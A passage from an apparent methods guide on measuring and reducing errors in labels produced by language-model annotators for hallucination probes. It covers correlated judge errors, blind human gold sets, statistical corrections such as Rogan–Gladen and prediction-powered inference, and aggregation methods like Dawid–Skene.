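Suppose the target model answers 300 of 1,000 questions wrongly. The annotator answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. It is wrong on 150 of the target's 300 errors and on 50 of the target's 700 correct answers. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the 150 questions they both get wrong, the annotator accepts 90 errors. It also rejects 50 correct answers, so the target appears to be 74% accurate instead of 70%.

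Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation in practice. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. An annotator's accuracy on one target model's text therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another's, and the researchers recommend measuring it separately for each pair of annotator and target.

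Later studies also find that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction.

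Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent judges. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. For nine leading models from seven families, the average correlation was 0.39 on a task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, which makes $n_{\text{eff}}$ about 2.2. Two judges with that correlation are worth about 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. This task is unusually open to interpretation, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

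### Why agreement within a family is weak evidence

When two annotators both accept an item, it may be correct or they may have made the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false statements that both accept:

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is what the correlation adds.

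Across 15 open models, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. The researchers measured these values with probes on the models' hidden states, but correlations between the models' written verdicts were similar overall. Suppose the first annotator accepts 20% of false items. The formula then gives these results for different choices of second annotator:

| Second annotator | False items it accepts | Correlation | False items both accept |
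|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

A second annotator from the same family would catch only about half of the errors the first one missed. Switching to a different family helps a little, but choosing a more accurate annotator helps more.

The measured benefit of using a model from a different family was even less certain. With one kind of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind, the difference was reversed, at 8.4% and 8.9%. Choosing an annotator from another company is still a sensible precaution against self-preference, but it doesn't make the annotator's errors independent.

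Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without human labels. A program gives each annotator two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "Mark Twain was born in Missouri" and "Mark Twain was not born in Missouri". If both annotators accept both statements, they have both accepted a false one. Across four datasets, this check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written verdicts, after an adjustment for their tendency to answer "yes". The check misses consistent shared errors, such as when both annotators accept the second statement and reject the first.

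### Having the annotator check its own labels

A second pass can catch careless mistakes, but its value depends on whether the annotator is given its first labels, works without them, or receives new evidence.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared versions of a related task, finding errors in a text. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions:

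| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text, in a new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The full history of writing the text | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The text and the original request, in a new session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The full history and its own first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a new session did significantly better than a second review by a model that could see its first. The new-session review wasn't significantly better than a single review in the original session, so most of the difference comes from the repeated review doing poorly. The evidence is limited because Song excluded one run of the single-review condition whose records couldn't be verified, and because the new-session and repeated reviews also differed in language. Still, the results give no reason to show an annotator its earlier labels and ask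 it to reconsider.

Hiding the first labels lets the annotator make a fresh judgement, so disagreements between the passes can reveal careless mistakes. But the annotator still sees the target model's answer and may accept it because it looks plausible. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, avoid this by having the model write a draft, plan questions to check it, and answer them independently before revising. An annotator could likewise answer "Where was Mark Twain born?" without seeing the response, and a program or another model could compare the two answers.

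If the annotator has learned the wrong birthplace for Twain, it will probably give the same wrong answer each time. New evidence, such as a search result or a passage from a biography, can correct this error. Repeating the searches from the first pass may only return the same pages, so the second pass should search differently, for example by looking up Twain's birthplace instead of the target model's sentence.

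The second pass should also cover items that the annotator accepted in the first pass. In the earlier gold set of 200 items, the annotator flagged 15 correct items and missed 10 errors. Rechecking only the flagged items could remove all 15 false positives, but the 10 missed errors would stay in the training data labeled as correct. If rechecking everything costs too much, rechecking a random sample of the accepted items will show whether the rest need it too.

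### Choosing a stronger annotator

Obeso and colleagues checked whether a stronger annotator would have changed their results. They labelled 224 responses by Llama-3.1-8B with both Claude Sonnet 4, their usual annotator, and the more capable Claude Opus 4, and scored two probes against each set of labels:

| Probe | AUC with Sonnet 4's labels | AUC with Opus 4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.923 |
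| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.933 | 0.941 |

The researchers conclude that their labels aren't overly sensitive to the choice of annotator. The slightly higher scores with Opus 4 also suggest that the probes hadn't just learned Sonnet 4's quirks, since they should then have matched Sonnet 4's labels better. But the differences are small, and the table has no error margins.

The comparison is weaker evidence about whether the labels are correct. Both annotators came from the same company and used web search, so they could have made many of the same mistakes, and a probe's score wouldn't reveal them. The researchers also don't report how often the two annotators agreed on individual items. The result suggests that paying for the stronger of two closely related models may change a probe's score very little, but not that a much weaker annotator, or one without search, would do as well.

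A model's accuracy on a task is a useful guide when choosing between annotators. Chen and colleagues found that judges that answered more questions correctly were also better at picking the correct answer from a pair, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. They recommend testing a prospective judge on the task itself before using it. For probe labels, each candidate could answer a few hundred of the dataset's questions without seeing the reference answers. Scores on the questions that the target model got wrong are especially informative, because on those questions the annotator needs knowledge the target model lacks.

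This approach stops working when the target model is among the strongest available. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* studies the related problem of estimating a model's accuracy. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The proof doesn't cover training labels, but annotators for the strongest models have the same basic problem. They need references, search results or people to supply information that no available model has.

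## Measuring how often the labels are wrong

To audit an annotator, a researcher has people label a sample of the items it annotated without seeing its answers. The researcher then scores the annotator against this gold set on extraction, span location and verification, and reports false positives and false negatives separately for each task.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should include whole responses drawn at random, so that people can find items the annotator missed. A random sample also gives a fair estimate of how common errors are, but it may contain very few of them. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of false statements in scientific peer reviews, two experts read 1,161 real reviews and found 20 hallucinations. At that rate, a random sample of 200 reviews would contain three or four, which is too few to estimate recall.

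A stratified sample takes a fixed number of items from each of several groups. Often the most useful way to form the groups is by the annotator's own label. Suppose an annotator has flagged 1,000 of 10,000 items as errors, and people check 100 items from each group:

| Annotator's label | Items | Checked | Real errors among them | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 700 |
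| Correct | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 180 |

The estimated recall is 700/880, or 80%. Without scaling up the two groups, it would be 70/72, or 97%. The 80% estimate is still rough, because finding 2 errors in 100 items is compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 7%, which puts recall between 53% and 93%. Checking more of the items labelled "correct" would narrow this range the most.

Items the annotator never listed are in neither group, so a stratified sample of listed items can't replace the random sample of whole responses.

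Items from the same response are also not independent. An annotator that confuses two people with the same name may mislabel ten dates in one biography, so 200 items from ten responses contain less information than 200 items from 200 responses. Resampling whole responses instead of single items accounts for this in the margin of error.

### Labelling it blind

People who see the annotator's label may accept a plausible answer that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a study of AI systems that plan workflows, GPT-6 Astra Pro sorted 60 planning failures into categories. Three reviewers examined its labels separately, and all three confirmed every label. The model may have labeled all 60 correctly, or the reviewers may have deferred to it in doubtful cases. The paper describes the result as confirmation, not independent agreement.

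*Refusing the Impossible*, the benchmark of invented code, is a better example to follow, because people first labelled its 138 gold responses blind. The full results were:

| Human label | Judge: hallucination | Judge: refusal | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 47 |

The judge missed 3 of 45 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 5 of the 93 other responses. Its recall was 93%, but because there were only 45 hallucinations, the 95% interval is wide, from 82% to 98%. In most of the eight disagreements, the request was solvable and the model had used a real package but invented one of its functions, so anyone using this judge can check responses like these first.

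The researchers also tested finer labels describing how the model had behaved, such as whether it had expressed any doubt. The judge and the people agreed on these in only 67% of the 42 hallucinations they both recognised. *HIVE* (2026), which detects hallucinations in diffusion language models, has a similar gap. In an audit of 120 examples, its automatic labels were 92.5% accurate on whether an answer was correct but 78.3% accurate on the type of hallucination. People also agreed with each other less often about the type (83%) than about correctness (94%). Because of these differences, each kind of label needs to be checked separately.

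At least part of the sample needs two independent human labels, to measure how much people agree. This takes a lot of work. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked every action and claim in 20 records of AI research agents at work, about 8,800 units. Each pass took 25 to 50 hours, at 10 to 20 seconds per unit. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 before discussing their disagreements. An audit that requires web searches will usually have to be much smaller, because finding an obscure date can take several minutes.

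### Scoring each step separately

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which step needs fixing. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, warn that scores for claim-by-claim checking can mix the quality of extraction with the quality of verification. Separate scores need different work from the human annotators:

| Step | What people do | What to report |
|---|---|---|
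| Extraction | Read whole responses and list every checkable item, without help | The share of items, and of errors, that the annotator also listed |
| Span location | Mark the exact words for each item on both lists | How often the probe would read the right token |
| Verification | Judge the items that the annotator listed, without seeing its labels | The false-positive and false-negative rates |

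Unaided reading matters because a model can miss many of the errors that people notice. *JuICE* (2026) is a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in stories and advice. Two native speakers and two language models marked each response independently, and people then reviewed all the marks. None of the ten models tested on the finished dataset found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked. The best recall on the whole dataset was higher, at 58%, because it also contained errors that models had found and people had confirmed. Building a gold set partly from models' findings can therefore raise models' measured recall. Cultural errors are probably harder for a model to notice than wrong names and dates, so these figures shouldn't be applied directly to factual labels.

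Some audits cover only what the annotator flagged. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 606 flags raised by an automatic verifier. Many repeated the same claim, so the researchers grouped them into 160 distinct cases, and a clinical expert confirmed 59 as true hallucinations. Some of the other 101 reflected gaps in the collection of guidelines or differences between versions, rather than mistakes by the verifier. The audit helps show how far to trust a flag, but it can't show how many hallucinations the verifier missed.

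For span location, Belikova and Rykov examined English responses that several people had annotated. In 22% of the pairs of annotations that differed, one person's spans lay inside the other's. They propose a score that accepts a narrower span inside a wider one. But an annotator that marked a single character of every error would score perfectly, so they recommend reporting an overlap score as well.

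### How Obeso and colleagues audited their labels

Obeso and colleagues checked their web-search pipeline in two main ways. First, a person used web search to label a random sample of 50 annotated spans without seeing the pipeline's labels. The person's labels matched the pipeline's on 42 of the 50 spans (84%).

The usual way to compute a 95% interval for a proportion $p$ from $n$ items is the Wilson formula, with $z = 1.96$:

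$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 42 out of 50, the interval runs from about 71% to 92%. At the lower end, more than a quarter of the labels would differ from a person's. A larger sample with the same agreement would narrow the interval:

| Spans checked | 95% interval around 84% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 71% to 92% |
| 200 | 78% to 88% |
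| 1,000 | 82% to 86% |

Obeso and colleagues don't divide the eight disagreements into false positives and false negatives, and the person may have been wrong about some of them.

They acknowledge a more serious limitation, which a larger sample wouldn't remove. The check covers only spans that the pipeline annotated, so an invented date that the pipeline missed could never enter the sample. A pipeline that listed only the easiest tenth of the items could get perfect agreement.

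To measure missed errors, they created texts with known mistakes:

1. They took factual passages from Wikipedia articles on varied topics.
2. A language model rewrote each passage as conversation without changing the facts, so that the annotator couldn't rely on having memorised the original.
3. A language model planted subtle errors, such as wrong dates, wrong numbers and misattributed quotations, and the researchers recorded where each one was.
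4. The usual pipeline annotated the results.

The 100 finished texts contained 904 planted errors.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted errors that the pipeline labelled as errors | 729 of 904 (80.6%) |
| Planted errors labelled as errors, among those in an annotated span | 729 of 729 |
| Annotated spans from unchanged text that it labelled as errors | 15.8% |

The pipeline gave the right label to every planted error it annotated, so the 175 misses arose in finding the items. Either the annotator never listed them, or it misquoted them and the program discarded the spans. A better verification prompt would not reduce these misses. The false flags arose in verification, when the annotator rejected a true item or couldn't confirm it.

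The recall figure is more precise than the human agreement figure. If the 904 errors were independent, the 95% interval for recall would run from 78% to 83%. They came from only 100 texts, so the real interval is probably somewhat wider.

Over-flagging also occurred in *LEMON* (2026), a hallucination detector for which Qwen2.5-32B labelled other models' responses against supplied documents. The researchers checked the labels and found that the errors were mostly false positives, especially in question answering and in text generated from data. Clear misses were rare. Obeso and colleagues' pipeline made a substantial number of both kinds of error, so the two rates need to be reported separately.

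### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) builds its benchmark from planted errors, mainly because natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, variable between models and costly to annotate. A researcher who plants an error knows exactly where it is.

But planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Obeso and colleagues note that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than the claims in ordinary model outputs, and that natural hallucinations can be more subtle. A planted error may also contradict the true sentences around it, as when a changed birth year no longer fits the person's stated age. A model's natural errors are more likely to be consistent with each other. The annotator may even be wrong about the same facts, which is less likely when the error is an arbitrary change.

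The difference could also go the other way, because changing 1911 to 1917 may be harder to notice than inventing an entire journal article. The rewriting model may also have introduced errors, in which case some of the flags counted as false in the 15.8% figure were correct. Obeso and colleagues saw no sign of such errors but acknowledge that they are possible.

Some indirect evidence comes from *GridAnchor* (2026), which detects false messages between AI agents that run energy systems. Its area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.846 when only planted hallucinations and their consequences counted as errors, and 0.457 when natural ones counted too. The strongest competing detector fell from 0.837 to 0.489. Both scores fell even though counting natural hallucinations raised the share of messages with errors from 3.7% to 9.1%, which would normally raise this kind of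 score. These are detectors and not annotators, but the size of the drop is a good reason to distrust a recall figure based only on planted errors.

Belikova and Rykov describe a compromise in which researchers cause a model to make its own mistakes, for instance by withholding a document it needs to answer the question. These errors are genuine, but the method produces too many of one kind.

For a probe dataset, it seems best to use planted errors for most of the recall test and have people read a few dozen ordinary responses in full. If the annotator finds a much smaller share of the natural errors than of the planted ones, the researcher shouldn't use the recall figure from the planted errors.

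### What these error rates mean for 1,000 entities

Suppose a model's responses contain 1,000 entities, of which 200 are false, and the pipeline performs as it did on the planted errors. It catches 80.6% of the false entities and flags 15.8% of the true ones:

| | False entities | True entities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 161 | 126 | 287 |
| Not flagged | 39 | 674 | 713 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

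Only 161 of the 287 flags (56%) are correct. The pipeline labels 83.5% of the entities correctly, but an annotator that never flagged anything would be right on 80%.

This calculation assumes that the pipeline lists every true entity, but the 15.8% applies only to spans it annotated. If it misses true entities as often as false ones, it will wrongly flag about 102 true entities, and 61% of its flags will be correct.

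The pipeline flags 28.7% of the entities when only 20% are false. A researcher who knows its error rates can correct this. Let $\theta$ be the true share of false entities and $f$ the share that the pipeline flags. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The flags consist of false entities that the pipeline caught and true ones that it flagged by mistake:

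$$f = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

$$\theta = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.287 + 0.842 - 1}{0.806 + 0.842 - 1} \approx 0.20$$

The correction changes the estimate less when the annotator is accurate. The judge in *Refusing the Impossible* found hallucinations in 54% of responses to impossible requests, and applying the formula with the judge's error rates from the gold set gives about 55%.

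The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. If the pipeline catches 60% of natural errors instead of 80.6%, the same 287 flags imply that 29% of the entities are false.

The formula corrects the total but doesn't change any individual label. The researcher now knows that about 200 entities are false, but 126 true entities are still labelled as errors and 39 false ones as correct, and the researcher doesn't know which ones. A probe trains on the individual labels, so correcting the total doesn't improve the probe.

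### How certain the corrected total is

The corrected total is uncertain because the error rates come from a limited gold set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. Their formula is for the share of correct answers. Rewritten for the share of errors, and without their small-sample adjustments, the variance is

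$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0}}{(s_1 + s_0 - 1)^2}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the corrected estimate, $s_1$ is the sensitivity, $s_0$ is the specificity and $n$ is the number of items that only the annotator labelled. The gold set contains $m_1$ errors and $m_0$ correct items. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

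Suppose the gold set is a random sample of 200 further entities, 40 of them false, and the pipeline's error rates are the same as before. The interval is then 20% plus or minus 9.0 percentage points. Having the pipeline label a million more entities would narrow the interval only to plus or minus 7.9 points, because the gold set would still be small.

The width of the interval also depends on how the gold set is divided between errors and correct items. With 100 of each, the interval would widen to plus or minus 10.1 points, because most entities are true, so the specificity matters more. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot set of about ten items of each kind and using the results to choose the division.

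They also give an example in which about 200 gold items bring the total width of the interval below 10 points. That isn't a general rule, because the corrected estimate there is 0 and the interval can't extend below 0.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the gold set more directly. It takes the share that the annotator flagged and subtracts the average difference between the annotator's labels and the human labels on the gold set:

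$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = f - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j - y_j)$$

Here $m$ is the size of the gold set, $\hat y_j$ is the annotator's label for item $j$, and $y_j$ is the human label. Both labels are 1 for an error. If the annotator flags 58 of 200 gold items and people find 40 errors, the annotator overstates the error rate by 9 percentage points. Subtracting 9 points from 28.7% gives 19.7%.

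A version called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the annotator's labels get. With a weight of zero, it uses only the human labels. For the example above, with 200 random gold items and 1,000 others that only the pipeline labelled, the margins of error are:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.0 points |
| PPI | ±6.2 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±4.7 points |

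The order of the last three fits the theory. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when the samples are large, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels. Rogan–Gladen does worse partly because it does not use the fact that 40 of the 200 randomly chosen items were false.

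For a researcher who only wants to know how often a model hallucinates, 200 careful human labels may give a better estimate than thousands of automatic ones. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than using the same human effort to label a random sample and ignoring the annotator. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their result implies that both must be above about 85%, and the pipeline's are slightly below that. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots, met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

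Rogan–Gladen doesn't need the gold set to contain the same share of errors as the full dataset, so it suits planted-error tests and gold sets with extra errors, where ordinary PPI would be biased. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it was the only one of the five methods compared that stayed unbiased when the two shares differed.

The formula assumes that the annotator's error rates are the same on both sets, which may be false when the responses come from different target models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this using the formula's denominator, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A judge no better than chance scores 0, and the pipeline in the example scores 0.65. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 when judging Gemma 3's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies every error in the estimate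 about elevenfold. In one comparison, reusing one set of error rates for both target models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. This is another reason to give each target model its own gold set, at least until a researcher has shown that the error rates are stable.

### Testing whether a model can replace a human annotator

An audit measures error rates but gives no rule for deciding whether they are low enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It compares the model with individual members of a group of human annotators, and the model passes if it agrees with the group about as well as a typical member does.

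At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the other people. Suppose three people label an entity "error", "error" and "correct", and the model labels it "error". When the test leaves out the third person, the model agrees with both of the others and the third person agrees with neither, so the model wins. When it leaves out the first person, that person and the model each agree with one of the other two, so they tie.

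Suppose the model beats one person on 7 of 100 items, loses on 10 and ties on 83. The person leads by 3 percentage points. Because a model is cheaper than a person, the test allows the model to trail by a set margin, and checks whether the person's lead is significantly smaller than that margin. Calderon and colleagues use 20 points when the people are experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowdworkers. With a margin of 20 points, the model clearly passes this comparison. With a margin of 10, the p-value is about 0.047, which isn't low enough after correcting for testing three people. The model passes overall if it passes against at least half of the people.

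Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped nearly every model.

When errors are rare, the basic test can pass an annotator that misses all of them. Suppose 5 of 100 items are errors, three people label all 100 perfectly, and the annotator calls everything correct. It loses to each person on 5 items and ties on 95, so each person leads by only 5 points, and the annotator passes even with the 10-point margin. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which is the one to use for hallucinations.

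The original test also requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, then replaces one label per item with the model's. It measures agreement before and after the replacement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two annotators. The model passes if disagreement, which is one minus alpha, rises by no more than 10% after allowing for sampling error. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.70, disagreement is 0.30 and the mixed group's alpha may fall to 0.67. The annotator that called everything correct would fail, because the test allows no added disagreement when people agree perfectly.

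About 100 items were often enough. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations passed with a standard prompt, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. Results depended heavily on the dataset, since every model passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on judging persuasiveness.

On one image dataset that also had true labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when people barely agree.

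Both tests measure agreement with people, so they can't detect a false belief that the people and the model share. For factual labels, one person who looks up every item may be a better standard than three who answer from memory. The original test has a version that compares the model with a single expert. Both tests need a fixed list of items, so a model that passes may still have missed many errors when making its own list.

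## Reducing label error: repeated annotation, filtering and human review

An audit gives the number of wrong labels but leaves them in the dataset. Researchers have several ways to remove some of them, and each works on a different kind of error:

| Remedy | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Voting over several runs or models | Mistakes that vary from run to run | Mistakes that most runs or models make |
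| Dawid–Skene weighting | Many mistakes by the weaker annotators | Shared mistakes, sometimes with extra weight |
| Keeping only unanimous items | Most doubtful labels | Unanimous mistakes |
| Human review of selected items | Mistakes among the selected items | Mistakes that the selection misses |
| Retraining the annotator on its own labels | Scattered mistakes | Regular mistakes, which can become more frequent |

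None of these methods helps with items that the annotator never listed. Running extraction again and pooling the lists can recover some of them. The web-search pipeline of Obeso and colleagues failed to annotate 19% of planted errors. If a second run missed 19% independently of the first, only about 4% would stay unlisted, but two runs of the same model will probably miss many of the same items.

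### Voting and shared errors

Suppose three annotators each put the wrong label on 20% of items, and the majority label wins. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

of the items, so voting removes about half of the errors.

Now suppose each annotator is wrong 70% of the time on the hardest fifth of items and 7.5% of the time on the rest, so each still mislabels 20% overall. Any two annotators' errors now have a correlation of 0.39, the same as the average that Kohli measured among nine leading models.

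| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| The majority is wrong | 10.4% | 17.0% |
| All three agree | 52% | 71% |
| Share of unanimous labels that are wrong | 1.5% | 9.7% |

Majority voting works on the easy items, where the majority is wrong 1.6% of the time. On the hard items it raises the error rate from 70% for a single annotator to 78%.

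A panel can even do worse than its best member. In one of Kohli's tests, the nine judges together were right on 77.7% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone on 84.2%. Five judges provided 90% as much independent information as all nine. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason first made their errors more similar. Finding the best judge takes human labels, so a researcher with a limited budget may gain more from a small gold set than from extra judges.

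With enough repeated runs of one model, voting returns whatever label the model gives most often, right or wrong. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label biased patterns of thinking in messages to therapists, five times per message. With one of the prompts, GPT-4 found "personalization" (taking undue blame for events) in all five runs on a message from a mother whose daughter heard voices, while GPT-4o found no distortion in any of its five. At least one model was consistently wrong, and more runs of either wouldn't have revealed the error.

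Agreement between runs also depends on the temperature. For GPT-4o, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 raised Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels) from about 0.53 to 0.63. The lower temperature gave the model no new information about the messages, so high agreement between runs is weak evidence of accuracy.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A simple vote counts every annotator equally. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, gives more weight to accurate annotators, and it can estimate their accuracy without a gold set. For labels of "error" and "correct", it works like this:

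1. Start with a guess about each item, such as the share of annotators that called it an error.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth, and calculate each annotator's sensitivity $s_j$, its specificity $t_j$, and the share $\pi$ of items that are errors.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is an error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the odds that an item is an error are

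$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \prod_{j \text{ says error}} \frac{s_j}{1-t_j} \times \prod_{j \text{ says correct}} \frac{1-s_j}{t_j}.$$

Suppose annotator A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, B and C have 0.7, and half of the items are errors. If A says "error" while B and C say "correct", the odds of an error are $1 \times 9 \times \frac{3}{7} \times \frac{3}{7} \approx 1.65$, a probability of 62%. The model therefore labels the item an error, although the majority called it correct. If only a fifth of the items were errors, the probability would be 29% and the model would label the item correct.

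It may seem odd that anyone can learn these accuracies without knowing a single true label. The information comes from how often the annotators agree. In the simplest case, half of the items are errors and each annotator is equally accurate on both kinds. If $p_A$ is A's accuracy and $a_{AB}$ is the share of items on which A and B agree, independent errors imply that

$$(2p_A - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{AB}-1)(2a_{AC}-1)}{2a_{BC}-1}.$$

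In the example, A agrees with B on 66% of items and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 58%. The formula then gives the correct value, $p_A = 0.9$.

### What the independence assumption costs

Now suppose B and C are closely related models. Each is still 70% accurate, but they make mostly the same mistakes and agree on 90% of items. The formulas then estimate an accuracy of 68% for A and 95% for both B and C. They treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, so they overrate B and C and underrate A, the best annotator. A simple vote would also choose B and C's label whenever they agreed, but the Dawid–Skene model would assign that label a high probability, so a researcher might wrongly exempt those items from review.

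Knowing each annotator's accuracy isn't always enough to combine their votes correctly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case in which two of three annotators agree with each other on 93% of items. For one pattern of votes, a calculation that uses each annotator's true error rates but assumes their errors are independent gives one label a 97% probability, when its true probability is 4%.

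They propose a model with an extra term for each pair of judges, to capture how often the two vote together. They compared it with simpler methods on three tasks, using six judges:

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, assuming independence | Votes with pairwise terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

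These gains are large for a method that needs no human labels, though it needs 1,000 to 3,000 items to estimate the pairwise terms.

Kohli's results are less encouraging. Dawid–Skene was less accurate than a simple vote on one of the four datasets (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on another (89.5% against 88.7%). A method that took correlations into account helped on one dataset but did worse than simple voting on another, even with access to the true labels. Using any of these methods without checking the result against a gold set would therefore be unwise.

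*GLAD*, a related model, gives each annotator one ability score and each item one difficulty score. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends GLAD when some items are inherently harder than others, and Dawid–Skene when annotators make one kind of error more than another. But modelling difficulty may not remove much of the dependence between language models. When Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

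Votes from only two annotators don't contain enough information to determine the parameters of the Dawid–Skene model. For yes-or-no labels, the votes provide three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify how programmers had used AI. It took the starting values from 400 human labels and added a mild assumption that each annotator is usually right. Keeping the human labels fixed throughout the calculation would be safer still, because the estimates can drift away from their starting values.

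### Keeping only unanimous items

A researcher can drop a doubtful item instead of settling it by vote. In the example with correlated errors, keeping only the unanimous items reduces the error rate from 20% to 9.7% and discards 29% of the data. Hard items make up about 10% of the remaining data, down from 20%, and 93% of them have the wrong label because the annotators are more likely to agree on the wrong label for a hard item than on the right one.

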